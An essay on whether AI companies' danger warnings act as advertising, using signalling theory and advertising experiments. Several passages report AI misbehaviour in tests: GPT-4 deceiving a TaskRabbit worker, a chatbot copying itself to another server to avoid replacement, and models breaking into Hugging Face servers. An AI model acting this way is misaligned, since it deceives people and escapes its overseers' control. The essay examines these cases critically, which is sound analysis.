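# Why a danger warning can be a more credible sign of an AI system's power than a boast

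## What is the claim that danger warnings advertise AI?

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems also warn publicly that these systems are dangerous. In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it too (Goudarzi, 2023). Companies in other industries do not usually talk about their products this way, and critics say the warning is a form of advertising. A system that could wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, so anyone who believes the warning also comes to believe that the company has built, or will soon build, something very powerful. They may believe this more readily than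 if the company had simply said so.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, John Thickstun of Cornell University interprets OpenAI's warnings since 2019 as a single campaign. He argues that by explicitly calling the technology dangerous, OpenAI implies that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged place in regulation.

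### The word criti-hype

People who make this argument often use the word criti-hype, which at first meant something rather different. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, which was later the subject of Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Vinsel was criticizing critics and academics who took boosters' most sensational claims about a technology, accepted that it worked as promised, and presented the promised effects as risks. If a company promises advertisers that its software can steer what people buy, and a critic warns the public about the same thing, both have asserted the same capability. *The Fallacy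 of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper on AI products that do not work, repeats Vinsel's example of disinformation researchers who adopted corporate talking points about recommendation algorithms that control people's purchases or votes. According to the paper, the algorithms can do little of either.

Warnings that advertise AI can do practical damage. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, discusses emotion recognition software, which supposedly reads feelings from faces. In 2021, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. The paper argues that this framing supports the makers' claim that the software can read emotions, which helps them sell it for hiring and other uses where people have no protection from it.

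Merkley had nothing to sell and no inside knowledge of the software. The people who build AI had both when they began to give the warnings themselves. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported the response of Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the industry, who mocked the "techbros" behind such fears: "Oh noes, we're building something TOO powerful". The extinction statement followed in May. By October 2026 the meaning of "criti-hype" had changed so much that Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defined it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

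The newer sense is harder to judge than Vinsel's. A developer has usually tested its model for months before anyone outside sees it, so its warning could contain information that a senator's cannot. But the developer also has a much stronger motive to exaggerate.

### Effect, intent and truth

People who call a danger warning "just marketing" are usually making three claims: that the warning makes the model look powerful, that the company gave it for that purpose, and that it is false or at least overblown. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers could test the effect by studying what audiences believe after they hear the warning, or what investors pay. Evidence of intent would have to come from the company's internal deliberations. Whether the warning is true depends on what the model can and will do.

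A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily people confuse the claims. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, resigned in September and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it as part of the sales pitch. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, allows that the risks can be real, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars. Coxon's denial concerns intent, and even if it is entirely sincere, the warnings could still work as advertising. Likewise, proof that talk of extinction had raised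 Anthropic's valuation would not be evidence about the probability of extinction. The warning on a bottle of drain cleaner that the contents burn skin is true, even though it may well help to sell the bottle.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas had already described the effect in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024). They write that talk of existential risk makes a company's technology look sophisticated, encourages investment, helps with recruitment by making the work sound important, and gives executives influence over regulation. Well-meaning academics, they add, can serve corporate interests this way unintentionally. They also report that some critics want safety researchers to acknowledge the benefit to companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". The paper describes a debate and doesn't measure the effect, and it lists whether AI companies benefit from attention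 to existential risk among the questions on which people disagree.

Other critics judge the sincerity of the warnings separately from their truth. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10 percent, believe what they say. But he disputes the truth of the warning. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own, and that the doom scenarios depend on treating a regularity in its output as an inner cause. Jones is harsher about motive, calling the predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism", but takes seriously the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

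Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' habit "doom trolling" and says it is a choice, since a firm could build and promote useful AI products without talking about catastrophe. That seems right, but a company that sincerely feared its own product would also choose to speak, so the choice alone does not show whether a company is sincere.

A company's motive for issuing a warning matters if it would lead the company to issue the same warning whether its model was powerful or mediocre. In that case, the warning should not change anyone's estimate of the model's power.

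### Signals, costly and cheap

Economists call this problem signalling. A sender knows something that a receiver would like to know. The sender says or does something, and the receiver draws a conclusion from it.

A used-car dealer knows whether a car is sound, but the buyer does not. If the dealer says "She runs beautifully," that is cheap talk, because it costs nothing to say, the buyer cannot check it on the spot, and a dealer with a bad car can say it equally well. A one-year warranty is more credible because it costs more to offer on a bad car. Suppose a major repair costs $2,000, and the chance of needing one within the year is 5 percent for a sound car and 60 percent for a bad one. The warranty then costs the dealer an average of $100 for a sound car and $1,200 for a bad one. If buyers will pay $500 extra for a car with a warranty, a dealer who offers one gains an average of $400 on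 a sound car and loses $700 on a bad one. Only sound cars will carry warranties, so a buyer can learn the quality of a car from whether it has one. The warranty is a costly signal, and the result is called a separating outcome because sellers of good and bad cars behave differently.

Now suppose the small print lets dealers refuse three claims out of four. The expected cost for the bad car drops to $300, which is less than the $500 premium, so every dealer offers the warranty and it no longer distinguishes anything. Economists call this pooling. A warranty that cost both dealers $300 would be equally useless, however painful they found it. For a signal to separate the two, the reward for sending it has to lie between the two costs:

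$$c_{\text{good}} < \text{reward} < c_{\text{bad}}$$

The receiver's side of the matter is a line of probability. Write "strong" for a sender with the quality in question and "weak" for one without it:

$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{strong})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{weak})}$$

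Under pooling, the last fraction equals 1, so the receiver's odds don't change. The less often weak senders give the signal compared with strong ones, the more she learns from it.

With AI, the sender is usually the developer, and the warning is a capability signal, a statement or act from which an audience infers how much a system can do. The warning's effect on the developer depends on the audience. The writer Cory Doctorow, in The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026), argues that AI marketing is aimed at investors, not the public. Investors look for a company whose largest profits still lie ahead, so a warning that its technology might take everyone's job can attract their money. Legislators may respond to the same warning by restricting the product. Hindustan Times reports that within days of OpenAI's announcement in 2026 that its models had broken into the servers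 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, US lawmakers moved to require a government "kill switch" for AI tools.

### What the warnings report

Many warnings first appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares system cards to product labels. The article stresses that companies volunteer this information, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that they do so because a frightening story is "the best advertising money can't buy".

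Some test results in a system card are dangerous capability findings, which show that the model can do something harmful, such as finding an unknown flaw in an operating system. Others are propensity findings, which show that it tends to do something harmful or unauthorised, such as deceiving its users.

Popular retellings often treat a test of what a model can do as evidence of what it would do unprompted. According to GPT-4's system card, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the story on television as proof that AI can already manipulate people. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts of the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, and found that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, given it an account, a credit card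 and the name Mary Brown, and stepped in when it lost track of the task. GPT-4 did come up with the vision excuse itself. The test is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 could fool a stranger when people set it up to try, but very weak evidence that it would scheme unprompted.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton drew a similar conclusion from a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. He took it to mean that the chatbot did not want to be shut down. The testers, from Apollo Research, had instructed the chatbot to pursue a renewable energy goal "at all cost" and had planted an email explaining how it could copy itself. Quanta Magazine treats these details as settling the matter, which goes a little too far. The instruction it quotes set the goal but left it to the model whether to copy itself, so the test gives some evidence of how a model behaves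 when told to pursue a single goal, though it does not show a will to survive.

### Why a warning might persuade where a boast fails

Three reasons recur for expecting people to believe a warning more readily than praise.

A warning does not sound like puffery, the vague praise of one's own product ("the smartest assistant ever made") that no reasonable buyer would rely on. The columnist Parmy Olson makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers persuade better when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially if their listeners are educated or sceptical. The parallel with AI is loose, because calling a product too powerful also praises it.

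A warning also seems to hurt the company that issues it. It may frighten off customers and attract regulators, and a company that holds a model back gives up sales, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-2 in 2019. A listener may reason that no company would accept such losses for nothing, but as the warranty example shows, the losses make the warning credible only if a developer with a mediocre model would refuse to accept them.

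A warning can also be easier to check than a boast. An outsider can't test the claim "Our model is brilliant", but if a company reports that its model has found a flaw in a particular browser, the browser's maker can look for it. It is less clear how well this works in practice. Olson herself found Anthropic's 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model difficult to judge without any insight into the model.

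Of these reasons, cost and checking could, under the right conditions, give the audience grounds for belief. But if a warning persuades only because it does not sound like a sales pitch, a company with a mediocre model can get the same benefit just by adopting the tone.

All three also depend on an assumption, because they support only the belief that the model is dangerous. To believe it is also powerful, the audience has to make a strength inference, concluding that a harmful or restricted product must be a strong one. Serazio jokes that "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Sometimes the developer makes the connection itself, as Anthropic did when it gave a large increase in capabilities as its reason for not releasing Mythos Preview generally, in a sentence that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes.

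But many dangerous things are weak. A car with bad brakes is dangerous, and nobody infers that it has a good engine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that one of her two main worries about AI is that people overestimate it and trust it with tasks it shouldn't be given, a danger that comes from weakness. In Popular Science, Baker warns about exploited labour, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. Investors are unlikely to take those warnings as a sign that the models are brilliant.

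## Why do audiences discount boasts, and does a warning escape the discount?

Buyers discount a developer's praise for its own model because the maker of a mediocre model can just as easily say the same. A warning from the developer escapes this discount only if makers of mediocre models are less likely to give one.

### Praise as cheap talk

The standard economic treatment of the problem is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. They found that when messages are free and the sender and receiver want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. They also showed that messages can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer.

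Suppose a model's ability lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The audience wants to estimate it as accurately as possible, and the developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact figures will not work, because a developer whose model is at 50 would report 60, the audience would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then add more. But two coarse messages can work, such as "modest" for below 30 and "strong" for above 30. The audience will then estimate 15 after the first message and 65 after the second. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Developers below 30 do better with "modest" and those above do better with "strong", so the audience learns something from the choice. If the developer wanted only 5 extra points, three messages could work. If it wanted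 25 or more, the audience could learn nothing from any message.

Laboratory subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences diverged. Receivers' actions also matched the truth less often, though this decline was only weakly visible between neighbouring conditions and much clearer between distant ones.

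A company selling AI is usually in a worse position than the developer in the example, since it wants the highest possible estimate of ability whatever the truth is. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 cheap talk*, messages from such a sender can be informative only if the sender is indifferent among all the messages it ever sends. If "our model is brilliant" raised the audience's estimate more than "our model is decent", every developer would say "brilliant". So when the sender cares only about the estimate of ability, the audience learns nothing from boasts.

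A message about two qualities can meet that condition if the sender loses on one what it gains on the other. Suppose one dealer says his car is fast but uses a lot of fuel, and another says his is slow but economical. Each description attracts some buyers and puts off others, and if the gains and losses balance, neither dealer wants to swap descriptions. "Powerful but dangerous" could inform in the same way if admitting the danger lost the developer about as much as claiming the power gained. But if the danger itself impresses the audience, nothing offsets the gain, and the warning is no more credible than the boast.

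### Puffery

US courts also discount vague praise, which they call puffery, and generally do not hold sellers liable for it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when taken alone. This immunity also makes vague praise less informative, because a bad pizzeria can use the slogan with as little legal risk as a good one.

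Unlike vague boasts, specific promises in advertisements can be legally binding, as the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* established in 1892. The company sold a device supposed to prevent influenza. It advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught the disease after using the device as directed, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the device, caught influenza and asked for her £100. The company argued that the advertisement was a mere puff, but the Court of Appeal took the deposit as evidence that the promise was serious and ordered the company to pay.

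A vague warning is as hard to test as a vague boast. Nobody can check today whether AI "could one day threaten humanity" or whether an assistant is the smartest ever made. But people have learned to discount advertising superlatives after hearing them all their lives, and they have had much less practice discounting a manufacturer's claim that its own product frightens it.

### Speaking against one's own interest

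Psychologists explain the discount on boasts by the motives listeners attribute to the speaker. *When transparency pays off* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano, 2022) summarizes the account most advertising researchers use, which goes back to Harold Kelley's "discounting principle" of 1973. If an acquaintance praises a car, a listener assumes the car is good. If the listener then finds out that the acquaintance is trying to sell it, the praise has two possible explanations, and the listener becomes less sure that the car is good.

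When speakers say the opposite of what would help them, listeners can't attribute the message to a motive to sell. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) give the example of a politician addressing environmentalists. The audience expects a speech in favour of the environment, because that would win its votes. If the politician argues the other side, listeners assume he is telling the truth and that the merits of the case outweighed his own interest. Petty and colleagues cite experiments from 1966 onwards in which people trusted a source more, and found its message more valid, when it violated their expectations in this way.

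One of those experiments, by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978), separated two suspicions a listener may have about a speaker. Under reporting bias, the speaker knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it. Under knowledge bias, the speaker is sincere but has a skewed view, perhaps because of his background. An AI developer that warns about its own model may allay the suspicion of reporting bias, since salespeople don't normally warn people about their products, but it does much less to allay the suspicion of knowledge bias. Employees who have spent years among colleagues who expect AI to transform the world may sincerely overrate what they have built. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic and so has less reason than a serving executive to promote its models, but he formed his opinion of them while he worked there.

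The politician example also works only because everyone knows what the environmentalists want to hear. It is less obvious what an AI company's audience wants. If Doctorow is right that the companies are really talking to investors, a warning about the enormous power of AI is close to what those investors want to hear. They would have no reason to treat it as an admission, though worried parents could.

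### Ads that admit a flaw

Research on two-sided advertising, in which the seller admits a weakness along with the praise, comes closest to an experimental test of the idea. Hernandez and colleagues cite many studies that found such ads more credible than purely positive ones, including a 2006 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by the marketing researcher Martin Eisend. In 2007 Eisend compared several explanations of the effect and found that the one based on listeners' judgements about motive fitted the data best.

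Hernandez and colleagues ran three experiments comparing how people who were more or less sceptical of advertising responded to one-sided ads and to two-sided ads, which admit a flaw. Admitting a flaw raised the sceptics' trust in the ad to the level of everyone else's, and this made them more willing to buy. The less sceptical people trusted both kinds of ad equally, and the admission did not change their intention to buy. If warnings about AI work the same way, they should improve a company's image most among people who distrust technology companies.

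But a more credible message is not necessarily more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices in message design. For two-sided against one-sided messages, across 107 comparisons and 20,111 participants, the average effect was a correlation (*r*) of −0.002, where 0 means no difference. They calculated that the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273, so admitting the other side may help one campaign and hurt the next about as much. These studies cover persuasion in general, not only advertising, and O'Keefe and Hoeken left out Eisend's meta-analysis because it counted several results from the same participants separately. Even so, the figures give little support for a general rule that candour persuades.

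Part of the explanation may be that an admission raises trust in the speaker while also lowering enthusiasm for the product. What the speaker does with the admission also matters. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that messages that raise and rebut an objection are more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raise an objection without rebutting it are less persuasive.

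Developers give warnings both with and without a reassurance. "Our model can break into computer systems, so we are giving it first to the people who defend them" describes a danger and presents the company as the solution. A statement that AI may well kill everyone within a decade offers no solution. If the results carry over to these warnings, those with a reassurance should help sales more, even though those without one sound more like confessions.

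AI warnings also differ in substance from the ads in this research. Hernandez and colleagues describe two-sided ads as usually praising a product on the attributes that matter most and conceding something on others. A hotel might praise its location and admit that its rooms are small. A warning that a model is too capable contains no such concession.

### When the warning fades and the trust remains

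One group of experiments comes closer to the criti-hype argument, since a warning of harm made a product more attractive. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, proposed that a warning in an ad makes people worry about the side effect but also makes the ad look more trustworthy. They predicted that worry would dominate when people decided at once about a product they could have soon. With more distance in time, people would think about the ad in more general terms, and trust would dominate.

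The four studies took place in Israel. In the first, 71 smokers saw an ad for a new brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning, and could order packs at $2 each. Half expected delivery within 24 hours and half after three months. In the second, 74 women saw an ad for an artificial sweetener and could order it either immediately or two weeks later. In the third, all 34 men saw a warning about an erectile-dysfunction drug, but some thought the drug would launch soon and others thought it would launch the following year. In the fourth, 76 men saw an ad for a hair-loss drug that could cause weight gain, and they rated the drug instead of buying it. This study used the same two-week delay as the second.

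| Product and measure | Soon, no warning | Soon, warning | Later, no warning | Later, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Erectile-dysfunction drug, attractiveness (7-point scale) | not tested | 3.74 | not tested | 4.67 |
| Hair-loss drug, attractiveness (7-point scale) | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

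In all three studies with a comparison group, the warning put people off in the short term and attracted them in the long term. The trust ratings fit the explanation too. In the hair-loss study, men who answered immediately trusted the two ads about equally. After two weeks, the trust ratings were 4.88 out of 7 for the ad with the warning and 3.35 for the ad without it. A follow-up on memory suggests how this happens. When women recalled the sweetener ad within minutes, judges classed 20.9 percent of their recollections as general ("I saw a warning") and the rest as specific ("you may experience weakness"). After some days, 63.2 percent were general. People apparently still remembered that the company had been open about the risks after they had forgotten what the risks were.

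The studies are small, averaging fewer than 20 people per group, and the results vary widely from person to person. Among the smokers who ordered an average of 5.16 packs, the standard deviation was 7.38, so a few heavy buyers may have produced much of the difference. Several comparisons barely reach or narrowly miss the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The general pattern is plausible, but the sizes of the differences in the table are probably not reliable.

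Steinhart and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether it mattered that the company had volunteered the warning, but the pilot failed because most participants did not believe the warning was voluntary. This suggests that the gain in trust does not depend on the company appearing to speak against its own interest. An ad may seem more balanced because it contains a warning, even if readers think a regulator required it. AI companies volunteer many of their warnings, so they might gain more trust than the cigarette brand did, but the public might not believe that those warnings are voluntary either.

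The timing fits AI fairly well, since someone may read in April that a model is alarming and decide in June whether to subscribe to it. But the experiments measured whether people trusted the ad and wanted the product, not whether they took a cigarette's cancer risk as a sign of its quality. The results therefore don't bear on whether people infer a product's power from its danger. They show how a warning could sell a product without making anyone think it is powerful.

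### Four kinds of statement

People debating criti-hype often compare a detailed warning, such as a report of a security flaw that a model discovered, with an empty boast, such as a slogan about the smartest assistant in the world. The warning is easily more credible, but it is also more specific, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its credibility comes from being alarming rather than flattering. That requires comparing statements that are equally specific.

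| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Boast** | "The smartest assistant ever made" | GPT-6 Astra saturates the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark |
| **Warning** | AI could lead to human extinction | Our models broke into the servers of Hugging Face |

Any developer could make either of the vague statements, whatever its model can do, and no test result would prove the developer wrong.

OpenAI made a specific boast in September 2026, when it wrote on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it has more or less exhausted the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores that month in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness,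 which is meant for comparing different companies' models, and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's claim is therefore fair for the Provider Adapter harness but clearly too strong for the Standard one. The boast was self-serving and selective, but outsiders could still learn far more about Astra from it than from a slogan, because it named a test that someone else could run.

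A specific warning is informative for much the same reason. OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face named a victim that could confirm or deny the break-in. A developer with a weak model would find that story hard to fake, just as it would a score of 62.7 percent.

The probability rule for signals can separate the two contributions. In an invented example, every developer, strong or weak, makes vague boasts, so these don't change the audience's odds that a developer is strong. Sixty percent of strong developers can make an impressive specific boast, but only 6 percent of weak ones can, so such a boast multiplies those odds by 10. Thirty percent of strong developers and 20 percent of weak ones give vague warnings, which multiply the odds by 1.5. Thirty percent of strong developers and 2 percent of weak ones give specific warnings, which multiply the odds by 15.

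On these figures, the ratio of 15 to 1 between the specific warning and the vague boast combines a factor of 10 for being specific with a factor of only 1.5 for being a warning. Someone who compares only those two statements may therefore overestimate how persuasive alarm is. An experimenter could find the real proportions by giving each of four groups one of the four kinds of statement about the same model and asking how capable the model is.

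O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures offer some indirect support for the view that detail is mainly what persuades people. Acknowledging opposing arguments made no difference on average, while giving more evidence had an average effect of 0.225. The range for a new study was 0.040 to 0.395, and only one other choice among the 30 also had a range entirely above zero. Specific recommendations persuaded slightly better than general ones, with an effect of 0.101, but this result concerns advice about what to do, not claims about products. More evidence also isn't quite the same as a more specific claim, so the figures make the view more likely but don't settle it.

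*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats two kinds of economic model as the ends of a continuum: cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. Where a statement falls on that continuum depends on how hard it is to fake, and being frightening does not by itself make a statement harder to fake.

Boasts may even have an advantage over warnings when claims can be checked. Suppose developers can hide a benchmark score but not falsify it. The developer with the best score will publish it. The next best will then publish too, so that nobody assumes its score is worse than it is, and others will follow for the same reason until silence suggests a bad score. Silence about danger is harder to interpret. A developer whose model found a way into a power station's computers may say nothing because it fears regulators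 or doesn't want to give criminals ideas.

### Which exaggeration is safer?

A developer that exaggerates what its AI can do also risks legal penalties in the US. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false statements about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000 to settle. That September the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, acted against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

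Those cases all concern flattering claims, so they do not prove that regulators ignore exaggerated danger claims. The law of deception also covers unflattering claims. If a company invented a frightening test result, investors who bought its shares because of it could complain of a false statement, just as they could if it had invented a sales figure.

In practice such a case would be harder to bring. Most warnings are about what AI "could" do, and a regulator can rarely prove that such a forecast was false when the company made it. The company can also reply that it was being cautious. And an agency that wants companies to disclose risks has a good reason not to fine one for disclosing too much. Steinhart and colleagues note that warnings about side effects protect a firm from liability, so the law may even encourage companies to warn.

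If enforcement does fall mainly on boasts, a weak developer that wants to look strong has a reason to overstate danger instead, because that is the safer way to exaggerate. The fines so far are too small to influence a company considering a trillion-dollar listing. Shareholder lawsuits could cost much more, and they too are easier to base on a false performance figure than on excessive caution. An audience that understood this would discount a vague warning at least as heavily as a vague boast.

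## Why would people take danger as a sign of power?

Even a trusted warning advertises a model's capability only if the audience takes danger as a sign of power. Researchers have studied such inferences in experiments, though mostly with medicines, cosmetics and groceries.

### From harm to strength

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's new model is strong. The developer reports that the model broke into a bank's computers during a test, and she believes the report. She thinks 60 percent of strong models could do this, but only 10 percent of weak ones. Out of 100 such models, she would expect 30 to be strong, of which 18 could break in, and 70 to be weak, of which 7 could. So 18 of the 25 models that can break in are strong, and her belief that this one is strong should rise from 30 to 72 percent. The probability rule for signals, known as Bayes' rule,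 gives the same result when written for a single belief instead of for odds:

$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{finding})=\frac{0.30\times0.6}{0.30\times0.6+0.70\times0.1}=0.72$$

How far her belief rises depends on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1. If only 6 percent of strong models and 1 percent of weak ones could break in, her belief would still rise to 72 percent. If weak models could break in as often as strong ones, it would stay at 30 percent.

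Some findings should even lower her belief that the model is strong. If the developer reports that the model recommends lethal doses of common medicines, and she expects this of 10 percent of strong models and 40 percent of weak ones, her belief should fall to about 10 percent. This news is at least as alarming as the break-in, but the formula doesn't take into account how alarming a finding is.

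Her trust in developers matters too. Suppose she thinks that half of the developers whose models can't break into the bank would claim the break-in anyway. Then 24 of the 30 developers with strong models and 38.5 of the 70 with weak ones would report it, and the same report would raise her belief only to about 38 percent.

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured what ratio real audiences assume when they read a warning about AI. The experiments on consumer products test whether people tend to link harm or restriction to strength, not whether they would be right to do so with AI.

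### Restricted products seem stronger

The closest evidence comes from *Consumers Believe Legal Products Are Less Effective Than Illegal Products* (Gershon, Lieberman and Scott, 2025). It reports eight studies with American participants, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data. In the first study, people imagined that a friend had taken a weight-loss and muscle drug for eight months and had gone from 26 to 16 percent body fat. They then chose which of seven photographs best showed the result. Although everyone had the same figures, people who had read that the drug was illegal chose photographs showing more change than those who had read that it was legal.

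The next two studies used before-and-after pictures of eyelashes and teeth. Participants in the teeth study could earn a 10-cent bonus by picking the correct shade, and the difference appeared in that study too. In later studies, participants judged how well "Stava", a fictional herbal drink, would relieve pain. In the table, *d* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

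| Product and information given | Participants | Measure | Legal | Illegal | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss drug | 901 in three groups | Change in photograph, 1–7 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 0.20 |
| Eyelash serum | 293 | Growth in inches | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Teeth whitener | 300 | Whiteness, 1–8 | 6.67 | 7.05 | 0.34 |
| Stava | 384 | Effectiveness, 1–7 | 4.22 | 4.71 | 0.37 |
| Stava, nothing about access | 1,142 in four groups | Effectiveness, 1–7 | 4.35 | 4.83 | 0.37 |
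| Stava, "government strictly limits access" | same study | Effectiveness, 1–7 | 4.80 | 4.92 | not significant |
| Stava, nothing about potency | 765 in four groups | Effectiveness | 4.51 | 5.04 | 0.42 |
| Stava, as potent as a typical illegal painkiller | same study | Effectiveness | 5.20 | 5.23 | not significant |

Gershon and colleagues attribute the results to people's beliefs about access. Governments often restrict strong products more than weak ones, as they do with liquor and beer, so people assume that a restricted product is strong. They expect a strong product to have larger effects, both good and bad. In the study of 384 people, those who read that Stava was illegal rated it as stronger, more effective and less safe.

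The last four rows of the table test this explanation. Adding one sentence about limited access made legal Stava seem almost as effective as illegal Stava. The gap in perceived strength shrank by only about half, so people seem to infer something from illegality besides limited access. Information about potency removed both gaps.

A further study tested danger on its own, and its result counts somewhat against the criti-hype argument. Gershon and colleagues told some of its 747 participants that a drug safety assessment had found Stava "relatively unsafe". These participants believed this but didn't think the drink worked any better. They rated its effectiveness slightly lower, though not significantly so. In the earlier study of 384 people, the correlation between worries about safety and expected effectiveness was also only 0.02.

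If people think about AI in the same way, withholding a model may make it seem considerably more powerful, but calling it unsafe may not help at all. Anthropic did both at once when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in 2026, so we can't tell from the public's reaction which of the two impressed people.

Danger may still sometimes imply strength despite this result, because the warning about Stava mentioned only unspecified side effects, which a weak painkiller can also have. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was therefore probably close to 1. A warning that two glasses would stop a person's heart might have worked differently. Similarly, "our model broke into a bank" is much better evidence of a model's power than "our model is unsafe," which is only slight evidence.

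Gershon and colleagues also distinguish strength from effectiveness. A strong product has large effects of some kind, while an effective one does what its user wants. Viagra is a strong drug, but it failed in trials as a treatment for high blood pressure and angina. In the study of 384 people, illegality raised perceived strength by 0.73 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by only 0.37. A warning could therefore do much more to persuade people that a model is powerful than that it would be useful at work.

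A supplementary experiment by Gershon and colleagues hints that critics who don't want to advertise a product may do better to say it doesn't work than to say it's unsafe. The researchers studied Adderall, a prescription stimulant that some students take to help them study. They showed one of three advertisements to 754 students who had never been diagnosed with ADHD. All three said that using the drug without a prescription was illegal. Adding that it was ineffective reduced students' interest in using it, while adding that it was unsafe made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because the two additions did not differ significantly from each other, but it fits Lee Vinsel's complaint about critics who accept that a technology works and argue only about its harms.

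### No pain, no gain

Some people also take a product's unpleasantness as a sign that it works. *The effect of a no-pain, no-gain lay theory on product efficacy perceptions* (Kramer, Irmak and colleagues, 2012) compared a bad-tasting cough syrup with a good-tasting one. People who enjoy thinking things through (those with a high "need for cognition") expected the bad-tasting syrup to work better. Taste did not affect the others' expectations. In a second study, people who took allergy medicines expected one with common side effects to work better than one with rare side effects.

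A third study found the same pattern for a painkiller, again among people with a high need for cognition, but only when the painkiller had been on the market for a relatively long time. Time on the market might matter because a drug that doctors and patients have kept using for years despite its side effects presumably does some good, whereas a new drug with the same side effects may disappear within months. A newly announced AI model is like the new drug. If this explanation is right, a warning at launch should impress people less than the same warning about a model that businesses have kept using despite it.

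Surprisingly, it was the careful thinkers who inferred that a nasty product must be a good one. Investors and technical buyers have reason to think hard about what they read, so they may be more open than casual readers to the inference that a dangerous AI system is a powerful one.

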